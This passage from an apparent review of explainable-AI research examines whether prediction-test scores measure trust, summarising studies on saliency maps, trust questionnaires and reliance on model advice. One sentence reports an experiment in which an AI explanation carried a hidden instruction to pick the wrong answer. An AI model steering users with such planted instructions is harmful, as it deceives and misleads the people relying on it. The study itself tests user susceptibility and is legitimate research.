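| 1 | No | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | No | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | No | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | Yes | 6 | 8 |
| 5 | Yes | 7 | 7 |
| 6 | Yes | 8 | 6 |

The group with explanations averages higher on both measures, with 7 labels predicted against 3 and a trust rating of 7 against 4. Yet within each group, the person who predicted the most labels reported the least trust. This could happen if explanations make a classifier look more impressive to everybody, while the people who study it most closely notice more of its mistakes.

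Pooling all six people hides the pattern within each group. Their prediction scores and trust ratings have a correlation of 0.63 because the difference between the groups outweighs that pattern. To see the pattern, a researcher has to compare people who saw the same kind of explanation, or remove the group differences first. Conversely, two groups with the same averages may contain a strong link between individual scores and ratings.

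### When one measure moves without the other

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared ratings, predictions and mathematical metrics for the same explanations in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*. Their 166 participants, all graduates in information or communication technology, each saw one of three kinds of saliency map for a ResNet-50 classifier. One of these kinds, Guided Backpropagation, mostly highlights the edges of important features.

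In each of 12 trials, participants studied three images of one class, such as ostriches, along with their maps. They then estimated what percentage of that class the classifier would get right and predicted which of six more images it would classify correctly. This second task is the kind of prediction test that JPT and JNT require. At the end, participants rated their satisfaction with the maps and their trust in both the maps and the classifier.

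Kares and colleagues also calculated seven metrics for each kind of map. Three test whether the map highlights the pixels that matter, for example by deleting the highlighted pixels and measuring how far the classifier's confidence falls. The others measure how concise the map is, how much it changes when the image changes slightly, and how much of it lies on the object.

| Map | Trust in the classifier (1–5) | Average error in estimated accuracy | Images misjudged | Metrics on which it was best |
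|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 3.22 | 18.1 points | 37% | 2 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 3.19 | 20.3 points | 39% | 4 |
| LIME | 3.27 | 21.3 points | 40% | 1 |

Neither trust nor satisfaction differed significantly between the groups. Users estimated the model's accuracy significantly better with Grad-CAM than with either of the other maps, and they misjudged fewer images with it than with LIME. Guided Backpropagation did best on the metrics. A researcher who used only one of these measures could therefore have chosen Grad-CAM, chosen Guided Backpropagation or found no significant difference between the maps.

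The metrics did not predict people's accuracy well on individual trials either. With Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, people's estimates were better when more of the map lay on the object, as the researchers had expected. But with Grad-CAM and LIME, people made larger errors when the maps were more stable, and several other metrics also had the opposite of the expected relationship with error for at least one kind of map.

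The lack of a difference in trust is weaker evidence than it seems that the score and reported trust disagree. Grad-CAM's advantage over LIME was only about three points on each prediction measure. If people's trust had a correlation of 0.3 with their ability to estimate accuracy, an advantage of this size would raise average trust by less than 0.2 points on the five-point scale. The margin of error was about 0.3, so the experiment could not have detected that increase. Its main analyses also compare the three groups, so they do not show whether the participants who predicted best reported more or less trust than the rest.

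In *Explainable Goal Recognition* (Alshehri, Miller and Vered, 2023), users' prediction accuracy and trust rose together. The study tested explanations of a system that watches someone play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse, and infers where the player means to put them. Each explanation names the move that best supports the system's answer and the move the player would have made if aiming for a different place. Sixty people watched six short clips and said which goal the system would predict, and half of these people were given explanations.

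The explanation group made better predictions (p = 0.05). It also gave higher ratings on two of four statements about trust, reliability (p = 0.04) and safety (p = 0.02). Ratings for confidence (p = 0.12) and predictability (p = 0.18) did not differ significantly between groups, so the explanation group did not clearly rate the system as more predictable even though it predicted the system better.

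Alshehri and colleagues conclude that their explanations improved both prediction and trust, but each result is only just significant. With four statements to test, a cautious researcher would require a p-value below about 0.0125 for each, and none of the four meets that standard. The prediction result is also weak because participants saw an explanation of the same clip they were asked about, which may have helped them work out the answer. A measure of "behavioural trust" followed the same pattern as the ratings, but the researchers calculated it from the prediction scores, so it is not separate evidence.

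They hypothesized that better understanding fosters trust. If so, average prediction accuracy and average trust ratings could rise together, but they could also rise together if the explanations improved some people's predictions and raised other people's trust. Testing the hypothesis would require comparing each person's predictions with that person's ratings.

### People often don't know how well they predict

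Ratings and predictions can disagree because people cannot report mistakes they have not noticed. In the saliency-map experiment by Kares and colleagues, 96% of participants agreed after two practice trials that they understood well how to use the maps to evaluate a classifier. They then misjudged 37 to 40% of the images, which the researchers describe as only slightly better than chance.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tracked when people realize that they understand an AI model less well than they thought. The study measured how well people felt they understood the model, not how much they trusted it. It drew on the illusion of explanatory depth, a finding from psychology that people think they understand how a bicycle or a crossbow works until someone asks them to explain it. The researchers suspected that explanations of individual decisions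 would create the same illusion about an AI model.

The model estimated the risk that a borrower would fail to repay a loan. Participants explored a table of 16 loan requests. SHAP-based shading in red or blue showed how much each fact about the borrower raised or lowered the estimate. Participants then wrote down how they thought the model worked, took an eight-question prediction test, and saw their results. After each step, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. Forty people did this with a researcher present by video, and 107 online workers did it alone. The online workers also rated their understanding at the start, after seeing the model's estimates but no explanations.

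| Rating given after | With a researcher | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing estimates only | not asked | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Taking the prediction test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing the test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Taking the test did not lower people's ratings, and the average rose slightly in the group with a researcher. The only significant drops came when people in that group wrote an explanation and, later, when people in both groups saw how they had done. Participants had learned something, though less than they thought. On average, they answered 2.85 questions correctly with a researcher and 2.66 alone, while guessing would have earned 1.86.

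The people who worked alone were also more confident in their predictions, although their answers were further from the model's. One group was recruited through a university mailing list and the other through a crowdsourcing site, so the researcher's presence may not explain this difference. But in this case too, the group that predicted better did not give the higher ratings.

The correlation between a prediction score and a rating may depend on when people give the rating. If they rate a model before they learn their test results, the rating cannot reflect mistakes they don't know about, and a weak correlation may reflect their self-knowledge more than the quality of the test. If they rate it afterwards, the correlation may be stronger only because the researcher has told them their score. Chromik and colleagues found that people who had answered fewer questions correctly tended to lower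 their ratings more. A useful design would collect ratings both before and after people learn their results and report the two correlations separately.

Explanations can improve both how well users feel they understand a model and how well they do when tested. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (2019), Cheng, Wang and colleagues had 199 people use different interfaces to learn how an algorithm made university admissions decisions. According to Chromik and colleagues, interactive explanations improved both self-reported and tested understanding. But in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, the experiment on film reviews and income records, people's ratings of explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them in the counterfactual test.

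### When a correlation is partly built in

Questionnaire scores tend to agree better with one another than with performance. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, asked 286 people to answer 14 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, with suggestions from a virtual agent that was right on nine. Each participant saw one of seven kinds of explanation or none. They then completed an established trust questionnaire and a new 30-item questionnaire about the explanations.

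The new questionnaire covers "simulatability", a word that usually refers to a prediction test. Here, participants said whether they agreed with statements such as one saying that they could retrace how the agent reached its answer, and nobody checked whether they could.

Ratings on the new questionnaire had a correlation of 0.56 with ratings on the trust questionnaire. The number of questions people answered correctly had a correlation of only about 0.15 with either questionnaire. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is about 31% for the two questionnaires and 2% for correct answers and trust.

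Silva and colleagues point out that the questionnaires have no items in common, and that one is about the agent while the other is about its explanations. But the same people completed both at the end of the same session, so someone who had enjoyed the task, or who tends to agree with statements, would probably have scored high on both. The figure of 0.15 also doesn't show how a prediction score relates to trust, because participants were answering the questions themselves, not predicting the agent's answers. The study therefore supports a link between feeling that an agent is understandable and feeling trust in it, but provides no evidence about people who can predict what an agent will do.

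Some trust questionnaires overlap with a prediction test. One of the eight statements in the Hoffman trust scale is that the tool's outputs are predictable, and Alshehri and colleagues included it among the four statements they used. If people who predict a model well agree more strongly with that statement, their total trust score will be higher even if they don't trust the model more in any other sense.

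This overlap could not explain a strong correlation, but it could produce a weak one that would be statistically significant in a large study. Suppose the prediction score correlates at 0.5 with the predictability statement and at 0 with the others, and the statements correlate at 0.4 with one another. The prediction score will then correlate at about 0.09 with the total of an eight-statement scale and about 0.17 with the total of a four-statement scale. Researchers can check for the effect by recalculating the correlation without the predictability statement. In the Sokoban experiment, the overlap does not explain the rise in trust, since predictability was one of the two ratings that did not rise significantly.

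### What would count as validation?

Psychologists test a new measure partly by its convergent validity, or how well it agrees with other measures of the same thing. *X-ToM* cites four works for a close correlation between trust and predictability: a taxonomy of trust in machines, an essay on what interpretability means, the 2018 guide to measures by Hoffman and colleagues, and a review of social science research on explanation. These works give reasons to expect a correlation, but they don't validate the test, which the UCLA group had only just designed. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) accepts successful prediction as a possible sign that trust has achieved its purpose, but warns that it "does not concretely verify the existence of trust".

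A simple correlation between prediction scores and how much users say they trust the model would be hard to interpret, because people who understand a model should trust it more than others do if it is reliable and less if it is unreliable. A good test of the score would therefore have the same people study a strong classifier and a weak one, then rate their trust in each. If the score measures justified trust, the people with the highest scores should show the largest gap between the two ratings. The UCLA experiment came close to this design by having people judge whether ResNet-50 or AlexNet was more reliable, but it had only four people per group and compared group averages.

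Researchers could also compare prediction scores with accuracy estimates like those that Kares and colleagues collected. If a person says that a classifier gets 60% of ostriches right, researchers can check that against its actual accuracy, which they can't do with a trust rating of four out of five. People with high prediction scores should estimate accuracy with smaller errors. Researchers could also ask how far a person would trust the classifier on each image, and check whether the ratings are higher for the images it gets right. But this is very close to asking whether the classifier will be right, so strong agreement with the prediction score would be less impressive. A more independent check would be whether people rely on the model appropriately.

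The score should also correlate less strongly with things it is not meant to measure. In the UCLA image experiments, the most important of these is users' knowledge of the classes. If scores followed users' ability to name dog breeds more closely than they followed any measure of trust, that would be a strong reason to doubt that the test measures trust.

How large a correlation to expect depends on how reliable the two measures are, meaning how similar a person's results would be if they took the same test again. Random error in either one hides part of the true relationship:

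observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the rating)

Suppose the true correlation between trust and the ability to predict the model is 0.5, and the trust questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8. If that ability averages 50% across people, with a standard deviation of 15 points, a test with eight images has a reliability of about 0.44. The observed correlation would then be about 0.30, and a study would need roughly 85 people to have a good chance of detecting it. With 40 images, the test's reliability would rise to about 0.80 and the observed correlation to 0.40.

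None of the experiments above reports this kind of comparison in its main results. Silva and colleagues correlated individual people's answers but gave them no prediction test, while the others gave prediction tests but compared groups. The data are not difficult to collect. *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (2023) had people predict a self-driving car's actions before and after an explanation, and gave them a questionnaire that covered trust. The UCLA group also had trust ratings and prediction scores from the same participants. With about 130 non-experts, the group could have controlled for differences between the explanation groups and still had enough people to detect a correlation of 0.30.

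## Does the score measure trust or understanding?

Even a strong correlation between prediction scores and trust ratings would not show that predicting a model is a way of trusting it, because that depends on what trust is. Some psychologists have made prediction a large part of their definition of trust, while more recently AI researchers have treated the two as separate.

### Predictability as a part of trust

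Rempel, Holmes and Zanna (1985), in *Trust in close relationships*, surveyed established couples and identified three components of trust. Predictability concerns whether a partner's specific actions are consistent. Dependability concerns the partner's character. Faith is confidence in the partner's motives, even in situations the couple has never faced. In their theory, trust rests mainly on predictability early in a relationship, then on dependability, and finally on faith.

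They defined trust broadly, as an expectation that depends on how likely a person thinks certain future events are. Forty years later, Rempel concluded from this definition, in *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships*, that any measure of confidence in an expected outcome measures trust, whatever its questions are about. By that standard, a researcher who asks users whether a classifier will get the next photograph right is asking about trust.

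The UCLA score, however, records whether the answer was correct, and this definition doesn't require correctness. Someone who is certain that their partner will be home by six trusts the partner to be home by then, even if the partner is always late. The couples' questionnaire doesn't check correctness either. One of its predictability statements, in the version on the questionnaire site PsyToolkit, is that the partner behaves very consistently, and nobody compares the answer with what the partner does. A yes-or-no prediction test also doesn't measure how sure people are, which Rempel thinks a trust measure has to capture.

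Muir, who studied how operators supervise automated plants, extended the three components to machines in 1987 and 1994. *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020) describes the resulting model. A machine is predictable if its actions are consistent, and dependable if operators can rely on it as a whole. Operators have faith in it if they expect it to handle situations its record doesn't cover. Muir combined these components with an older sociological account in which trust includes the expectation that others will do their jobs competently.

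Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, tested the model with a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. Operators could run a pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller, and they rated their trust in it. The ratings depended mainly on how competent the operators thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even if it didn't affect the plant's overall performance. The stages appeared in the opposite order from what Muir had predicted. Faith was the best predictor of trust at first, then dependability, then predictability. Lee and See connect the early faith with a written description given to operators of the automation's purpose.

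A machine's competence and predictability can differ. In some conditions, the plant's pump always delivered 10% more than the operator requested. An operator could learn to predict this error exactly, but the pump still performed badly. In other conditions, the pump made small random errors, typically of about 2%.

Jieun Lee repeated the experiment with students, nine of whom completed the main part. Trust averaged about 76 out of 100 for the pump with the constant error and 80 for both the accurate pump and the one with random errors. The differences were not significant, and the constant error was much larger than the random ones, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of predictability. But there was no sign that people trusted the pump with the constant error more because its errors were regular.

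In the replication, ratings of predictability did rise and fall with ratings of trust. They accounted for 42% to 83% of the variation in trust, depending on the stage of the experiment, while ratings of dependability accounted for 86% to 92%. With nine people, these figures are imprecise. They also come from a questionnaire that asked how far the pump's behaviour could be predicted, and the operators were not asked to make any predictions. This research therefore supports a link between trust and finding a machine predictable, but not between trust and predicting it correctly.

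### What prediction leaves out

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, by Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, sets two conditions for trusting an AI model. The person must believe that the model can keep a particular commitment, called a contract, and must accept being vulnerable to what the model does. Contracts can cover correctness, privacy or equal treatment of different groups. Vulnerability requires a possible outcome that the person wants to avoid and does not consider certain. A loan officer who uses an AI's credit scores is vulnerable because a wrong score may lead to a loan that the borrower never repays.

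A prediction test doesn't make participants vulnerable to the model. If the classifier labels a sheep "goat", the participant loses nothing, and scores a point if they predicted it. Paying people for correct predictions would not change this, because their earnings would depend on how well they knew the model, not on how well the model performed. Jacovi and colleagues compare an expert inspecting a model to a teacher assessing pupils. A teacher may know which questions a pupil will get wrong without depending on the pupil.

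Jacovi and colleagues apply this objection to questionnaires too, writing that asking people whether they trust a model with a trivial task does not measure trust. The objection is therefore not a reason to go back to questionnaires, but it does show that a prediction test needs something added before its result can count as a measure of trust.

A user can predict a classifier's decisions perfectly without trusting it to do its job. Suppose a classifier labels every animal "goat", and 20 of 100 test photographs show goats. Anyone who has noticed the pattern and can recognise a goat will expect the classifier to be right on those 20 and wrong on the other 80. JPT and JNT are then both 100%, so the justified trust score is 200%, the highest possible, even though nobody would use this classifier to identify animals. A user who foresaw all five errors of a classifier that was right on the other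 95 photographs would get the same score.

In the opposite case, a radiologist uses an AI that read 95% of scans correctly in a careful trial, well above the radiologist's own record. Its errors follow no pattern the radiologist can see, so the radiologist predicts that it will be right every time. JPT is then 100% and JNT is 0%, for a sum of 100%, the same as the average for random guessing. The radiologist still has a good reason to use the AI.

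Jacovi and colleagues would call this extrinsic trust, which comes from evidence of how a model performs and not from seeing how it reasons. People trust a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses in the same way. Such trust is warranted if it is caused by the model's ability to do what it is trusted to do, so that a change in that ability could change the trust. The radiologist would have trusted the AI less if the trial had found an accuracy of 70%. If the trust had come from a well-designed screen, it would be unwarranted, because the radiologist would have trusted a worse model behind the same screen just as much.

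The radiologist's situation is a typical one for trust. Lee and See argue that trust guides people when a machine is too complex for them to understand completely. Someone who could predict every answer a model would give, including its mistakes, would have little need to trust it.

Changing the question brings a test closer to trust. Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust*, propose asking users, case by case, whether they would use the model's output, and then checking whether the output was correct. They calculate two shares:

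- the share of the correct outputs that the user would use
- the share of the outputs the user would use that are correct

Their main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two shares, an average that is low if either share is low. F1 reverses the order of the two examples. A person who refuses every output of the all-goat classifier scores zero. The radiologist, who accepts everything, scores 100% on the first share and 95% on the second, for an F1 of about 97%.

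Someone who knew nothing about the trial would also get that 97% by accepting every output of the same AI. F1 rises when people accept an accurate model's outputs, whereas the sum of JPT and JNT rises only when they can tell its correct outputs from its incorrect ones.

### Accurate expectations as the basis of trust

The UCLA group can reasonably reply that the score was never meant to capture all of trust. Akula and colleagues write that they measure JPT and JNT by evaluating a person's understanding of how the machine makes decisions. In a footnote, they describe improving that understanding as the core aim of XAI and say their metrics are effective for evaluating it. On this reading, the score measures whether trust is justified by checking whether the expectations it rests on are accurate.

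A prediction test fits Lee and See's view of trust as an attitude based on beliefs, since it would examine those beliefs. If someone is wrong about when a classifier fails, any trust based on those beliefs is likely to be misplaced, even if it is sincere.

Jacovi and colleagues provide further support in their discussion of what it means to trust a model to be correct. They imagine a model that is right only half the time on a task with two possible answers, no better than chance. Users then learn from an explanation that its errors follow a pattern. A credit-scoring model, for instance, might be right much more often about some groups of applicants than others. Its accuracy has not changed, but users can now trust it in the cases where it does well. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trust in a model's correctness is about whether users have access to the patterns that separate its right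 answers from its wrong ones. The sum of JPT and JNT comes close to measuring whether users have that access.

So the score is relevant to trust, and a low one can be a warning. The radiologist's JNT of 0% is a limitation because it means every error will come as a surprise. But a researcher can't infer from accurate expectations whether a person would accept any risk from the model. The all-goat classifier and the excellent one both score 200%, though a sensible user would trust only the excellent one.

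A user's expectation can also be accurate without being justified. Jacovi and colleagues warn that people may predict a model's behaviour correctly for reasons unrelated to its trustworthiness. Yang and colleagues proposed that people who know little about a classifier tend to expect it to answer as they would. If the classifier happens to succeed on photographs that people find easy and fail on those they find hard, people who do this will score well without having learned anything about it.

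Jacovi and colleagues suggest testing whether trust is warranted by measuring it, making the model better or worse, and measuring it again. Researchers could adapt this to a prediction test. Half the participants would study a classifier that fails on dark photographs, and the other half would study one that fails on bright photographs. Everyone would then see the same new images and predict which ones their classifier would get right. The two groups would give different answers if they had learned from the classifiers they studied, but the same answers if they were relying on their own sense of which images are easy.

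Even a perfect test of expectations about correctness would cover only one contract. A person could predict every error made by a credit-scoring model without knowing whether it keeps applicants' data private.

### What "negative trust" adds

Akula and colleagues also call justified negative trust "mistrust". Measuring it separately is useful because a low trust rating can mean two things. Rempel uses "distrust" only for confidence that something bad will happen, and distinguishes it from low trust, in which a person has no firm expectation. A user who rates a classifier 2 out of 10 may be convinced that it will fail, a belief that could be right or wrong, or may not know what it will do and need more information.

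People can also hold firm positive and negative expectations about the same tool. Jacovi and colleagues quote Robert Hoffman, who was confident that his word processor would handle simple documents well and equally confident that it would crash on long ones. A middling rating would misrepresent both expectations. With JPT and JNT, a researcher could check each against what the program does. Such negative expectations are useful because a person who knows where an imperfect model fails can still use it elsewhere, so Jacovi and colleagues consider warranted distrust desirable.

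The UCLA definitions capture only part of this, because they sort every expectation into success or failure. A user with no idea has to guess, and that guess cannot be told apart from a confident prediction. Asking for a probability would separate the two. On a dark photograph, one user might give the classifier a 95% chance of being right, another 50% and a third 5%. In Rempel's terms, the first trusts the classifier, the second has low trust and the third distrusts it.

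"Negative trust" is still a misleading name for what JNT records, because a user can expect the model to fail while having any attitude toward it, including indifference.

### A more accurate name

"Understanding" would be a better label for the score than "trust", but it would still overstate what the score measures. Hoffman and colleagues treated the idea that good predictions indicate a good mental model as only a hypothesis. Anyone can predict the output of the classifier that labels everything a goat without knowing whether the cause is a programming error or a training set full of goats. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, nearly half of the participants who predicted best did not correctly describe the AI's rule.

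The most specific accurate name for the sum of JPT and JNT is therefore "accuracy in predicting a model's successes and failures". Successes and failures count equally in the sum. The percentages published in *CX-ToM* appear to measure something narrower, which "label prediction accuracy" would describe better.

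## Do people who predict a model well rely on it appropriately?

People who can tell when a model will fail know when to reject its answer, but they still need a better answer to replace it. In two sets of experiments that examined both how well people predicted a model and how well they used it, an advantage in one did not carry over to the other. Results have been more encouraging when researchers taught people where a model fails.

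### The other 28 cases

Consider again user B, whose model is right on 80 of 100 cases and who has a JPT of 80% and a JNT of 60%. She expects the model to be right on 72 cases, and it is right on 64 of those and wrong on 8. Suppose she follows the model on those 72 and answers the other 28 alone. If a is the share of the 28 that she gets right, then

correct answers = 64 + 28 × a.

If she always followed the model, she would get 80 answers right. The model is right on 16 of the 28 cases she doubts, so to beat that total she must get more than 16 of them (57%) right. If she gets only half of them right, her total is 78, two fewer than if she had ignored what she knows about the model and always followed it. If she gets 90% right, her total is about 89.

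The table compares her with user A, who always expects success; user C, who is more suspicious; and someone who predicts the model perfectly. The last three columns show the total number of correct answers, depending on how accurate the user is on the cases they answer alone.

| User | JPT | JNT | Cases answered alone | 50% accuracy | 70% accuracy | 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
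| B | 80% | 60% | 28 | 78 | 84 | 89 |
| C | 60% | 80% | 48 | 72 | 82 | 91 |
| Perfect predictor | 100% | 100% | 20 | 90 | 94 | 98 |

Users B and C have the same justified trust score, 140%, but B does better if both are right on less than 80% of the cases they answer alone, and C does better if both are right on more. A prediction score can't show which of them uses the model better, because it doesn't measure their own skill.

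Appropriate reliance depends on the user's accuracy on the cases where she doubts the model, which may be lower than her usual accuracy. For example, a photograph that is too dark for a classifier may also be too dark for her. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) argues that people working with an AI need to judge human performance accurately, as well as the AI's. Its method estimates how likely a person is to be right on each new case.

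When there are only two possible answers, a user could also reverse the model's answer whenever she expects it to be wrong. A perfect predictor would then get all 100 cases right. User B would get 76 right, including only 12 of the 28 cases where she doubted the model, because the model was right in the other 16.

All these totals are based on the assumption that people act on what they know about the model. People have to think about the model during a prediction test, but they may be thinking about something else when they have a decision to make.

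### A model that was easier to predict

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether making a model easier to predict also helps people use it. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model multiplied each feature by a fixed weight and added up the results. Some participants saw a version that used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw a version that used eight. Half of all participants saw the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while the rest saw only the model's estimates. The versions gave the same rounded estimate for all but one apartment, so differences in behaviour came almost entirely from how the researchers presented the model.

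The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom worked without a model. For each of 12 apartments, the others guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The researchers calculated two quantities:

simulation error = |m − uₘ|

deviation = |m − uₐ|

Here m is the model's prediction, uₘ is the participant's guess at that prediction, and uₐ is the participant's own estimate of the price. A small simulation error means the participant predicted the model well, and a small deviation means their own estimate stayed close to the model's prediction.

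For the ten ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature model with its weights had the lowest simulation error (p < 0.001). Yet they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without weights (p = 0.5). They reported slightly more confidence in its predictions, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Following the model more closely would have helped them, because its estimates were more accurate on average than their own.

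The other two apartments tested whether people would correct a large error. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model overpriced it because it added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who did not (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US average, produced the same pattern.

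Participants who saw no weights may have benefited from predicting the model badly. They seem to have assumed that it would account for the odd layout, so they guessed too low a price for its prediction, and that guess may then have lowered their own estimate. Participants who saw the weights predicted the model's high price more accurately and may have kept their own estimates close to it. Both effects would be examples of anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to move towards a number they have just considered.

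Two further experiments tested that explanation. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned about the model, and saw those estimates again when they made their final ones. Seeing the weights no longer made them worse at correcting the model. In the fourth, 800 people took part and nobody was asked to guess the model's prediction. People who saw the weights were again worse at correcting errors, so anchoring on a guess can't be the whole explanation. But the difference essentially disappeared when a message warned participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights gave people too much to look at, so they overlooked what was strange about the apartment.

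The researchers had used the same weights to design the test. They saw that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, so they created a three-bathroom apartment to exploit this. Knowing how a model calculates its output can therefore help someone who is looking for its failures, but the participants were trying to price apartments instead.

This is strong evidence that a presentation can improve prediction without improving reliance. The evidence about individuals is weaker because the main analyses compare groups that saw different presentations. They do not show whether the people in each group who predicted the model best also used it best. Participants also predicted a price rather than whether the model would be roughly right, so their answers do not give a JPT or JNT.

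### Predicting the AI or deciding with it

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared a prediction task with a decision task. Both tasks used the same 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of each meal's nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time.

In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. They saw the true fat content, so they did not need to know anything about nutrition. In the second, 102 other people answered the question themselves without seeing the fat content. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, 19 saw only the recommendation, and 18 had no AI.

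Participants who saw explanations got two types, each for half of the meals. One showed four plates that the AI classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

| Task and measure | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: trust rating (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Deciding: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
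| Deciding: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Deciding: trust rating (1–5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |

Similar plates helped people catch the AI's errors much more often (p = 0.01), but the prediction scores did not indicate that they would. The trust ratings were no better a guide, because they reversed between the two tasks. People predicting the AI gave higher ratings with similar plates, while people making decisions gave higher ratings with the ingredient lists, which made them more likely to accept a wrong answer. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

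The prediction task may have been too weak a test of knowledge to forecast anything. Participants knew the true answer and had only two options, so predicting the AI's answer also meant predicting whether it would be right. They were correct on about 40% of the cases with faulty explanations, which implies about 72% on the rest. If the AI was wrong in exactly the cases with faulty explanations, JNT was about 40% and JPT about 72%. Their sum, 112%, is not far above the 100% expected from guessing. Participants would have made 75% of predictions correctly, 11 points more than they did, if they had always expected the AI to be right. The experiments therefore show that this prediction task was a poor way to choose between explanations. They can't show how people who knew the AI well would have used it, and different people did the two tasks.

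Buçinca and colleagues think the results differed because the two tasks require different amounts of mental effort. People have to study the AI to do a prediction task properly, but when making a decision they can accept its recommendation and ignore the explanation. In a small follow-up, 11 people made decisions while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar plates, as most people had in the prediction task, perhaps because talking made them pay more attention to the explanations.

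Later evidence supports the idea that people often skip explanations. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. One of the AI's explanations contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong option, and 87% of the participants who saw that explanation did not follow the instruction. The AI had agreed with everyone's first choice in that case, so they had little reason to read further. Across the experiment, people took a little over half as long to make their final decision when the AI agreed with them as when it did not.

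### Teaching people where a model fails

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how the pattern of an AI's errors affects people's mental models of the AI and how well the person and AI perform together. They varied how simple the pattern was, how consistently the AI followed it, and how many features described each case. An AI that always fails on older patients with high blood pressure, for example, has a simple and consistent pattern. People found such patterns easier to learn, and *Who Should I Trust* cites the group's finding that a good mental model can help people perform better.

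In the game with the AI called Marvin, players could accept its answer or have the correct one worked out for no reward. A player who had learned when Marvin fails could avoid losses by accepting only its other answers. Bansal and colleagues designed the game so that players' expertise in the task would not affect the results. The design also means that players who doubt Marvin don't have to find the right answer themselves, which is the difficulty user B faces in her 28 cases. The game therefore makes it easier to turn good predictions into good decisions.

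In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) used a harder task, in which online workers answered questions that required several pieces of information, with an AI's help. Before the main task, workers solved a small set of examples meant to show them when to rely on the AI. The researchers assumed that people judge a new case by the most similar example they remember, and chose the examples to teach the AI's strengths and weaknesses under that assumption. Workers then wrote rules describing where the AI fails.

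Workers who drew the right lessons from the examples performed better in the main task. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of group averages that people who know a model's failures use it well. But these workers may also have been more careful or skilled, which would have improved their performance anyway.

Another approach is to tell people how a model behaves, so that they don't have to learn it from examples. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers find out how an AI performs on particular groups of cases and describe this to users.

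These results may differ from those of the apartment experiments because participants learned different things. Participants who saw the apartment model's weights knew how it calculated a price, but they had to work out when the price would be wrong. The teaching studies focused on the model's failures. This suggests that being able to predict when a model will be right helps people rely on it appropriately more than being able to predict its output does, though none of these experiments compared the two directly.

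### Recording what people decide

To find out whether people rely on a model appropriately, researchers have to record users' decisions. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which a user's final answer matches the model's. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) used a numerical version of this measure with 1,058 people who guessed ages from photographs. It defined trust as how close a person's guess was to the model's. Saliency maps that highlighted the background instead of the face did not significantly reduce trust by this measure. One participant noticed that the maps were poor but accepted the model's guesses because the ages sounded mostly right.

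Agreement is a seriously flawed measure of appropriate reliance. *Toward a novel measure of user trust in XAI systems* (2026) illustrates this with a model that is right on half of its cases. A user who accepts every output gets the maximum score of 1, while a user who accepts every correct output and rejects every wrong one gets 0.5.

Agreement also includes answers that users had reached on their own, so some researchers count changes of answer instead. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) measured how often people changed their predictions to match the model's, alongside their self-reported trust. For numerical estimates, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

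weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| ÷ |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is the person's first estimate, u₂ is their final estimate and m is the model's estimate. Suppose the model values an apartment at $1.2 million. A person who moves from $800,000 to $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5, while a person who starts at $1 million and stays there has a weight of 0. Their final estimates are equally close to the model's, but only the first person used its advice.

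Even a person's first estimate may depend on the model. In a pilot for their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked for each first estimate just before showing the model's prediction. People who saw the two-feature model with its weights made first estimates closer to its predictions, probably because they had learned the weights from previous apartments. For the experiment itself, the researchers therefore collected all the first estimates before introducing the model. The weight of advice then did not differ significantly between the two-feature model with weights and the eight-feature model without them.

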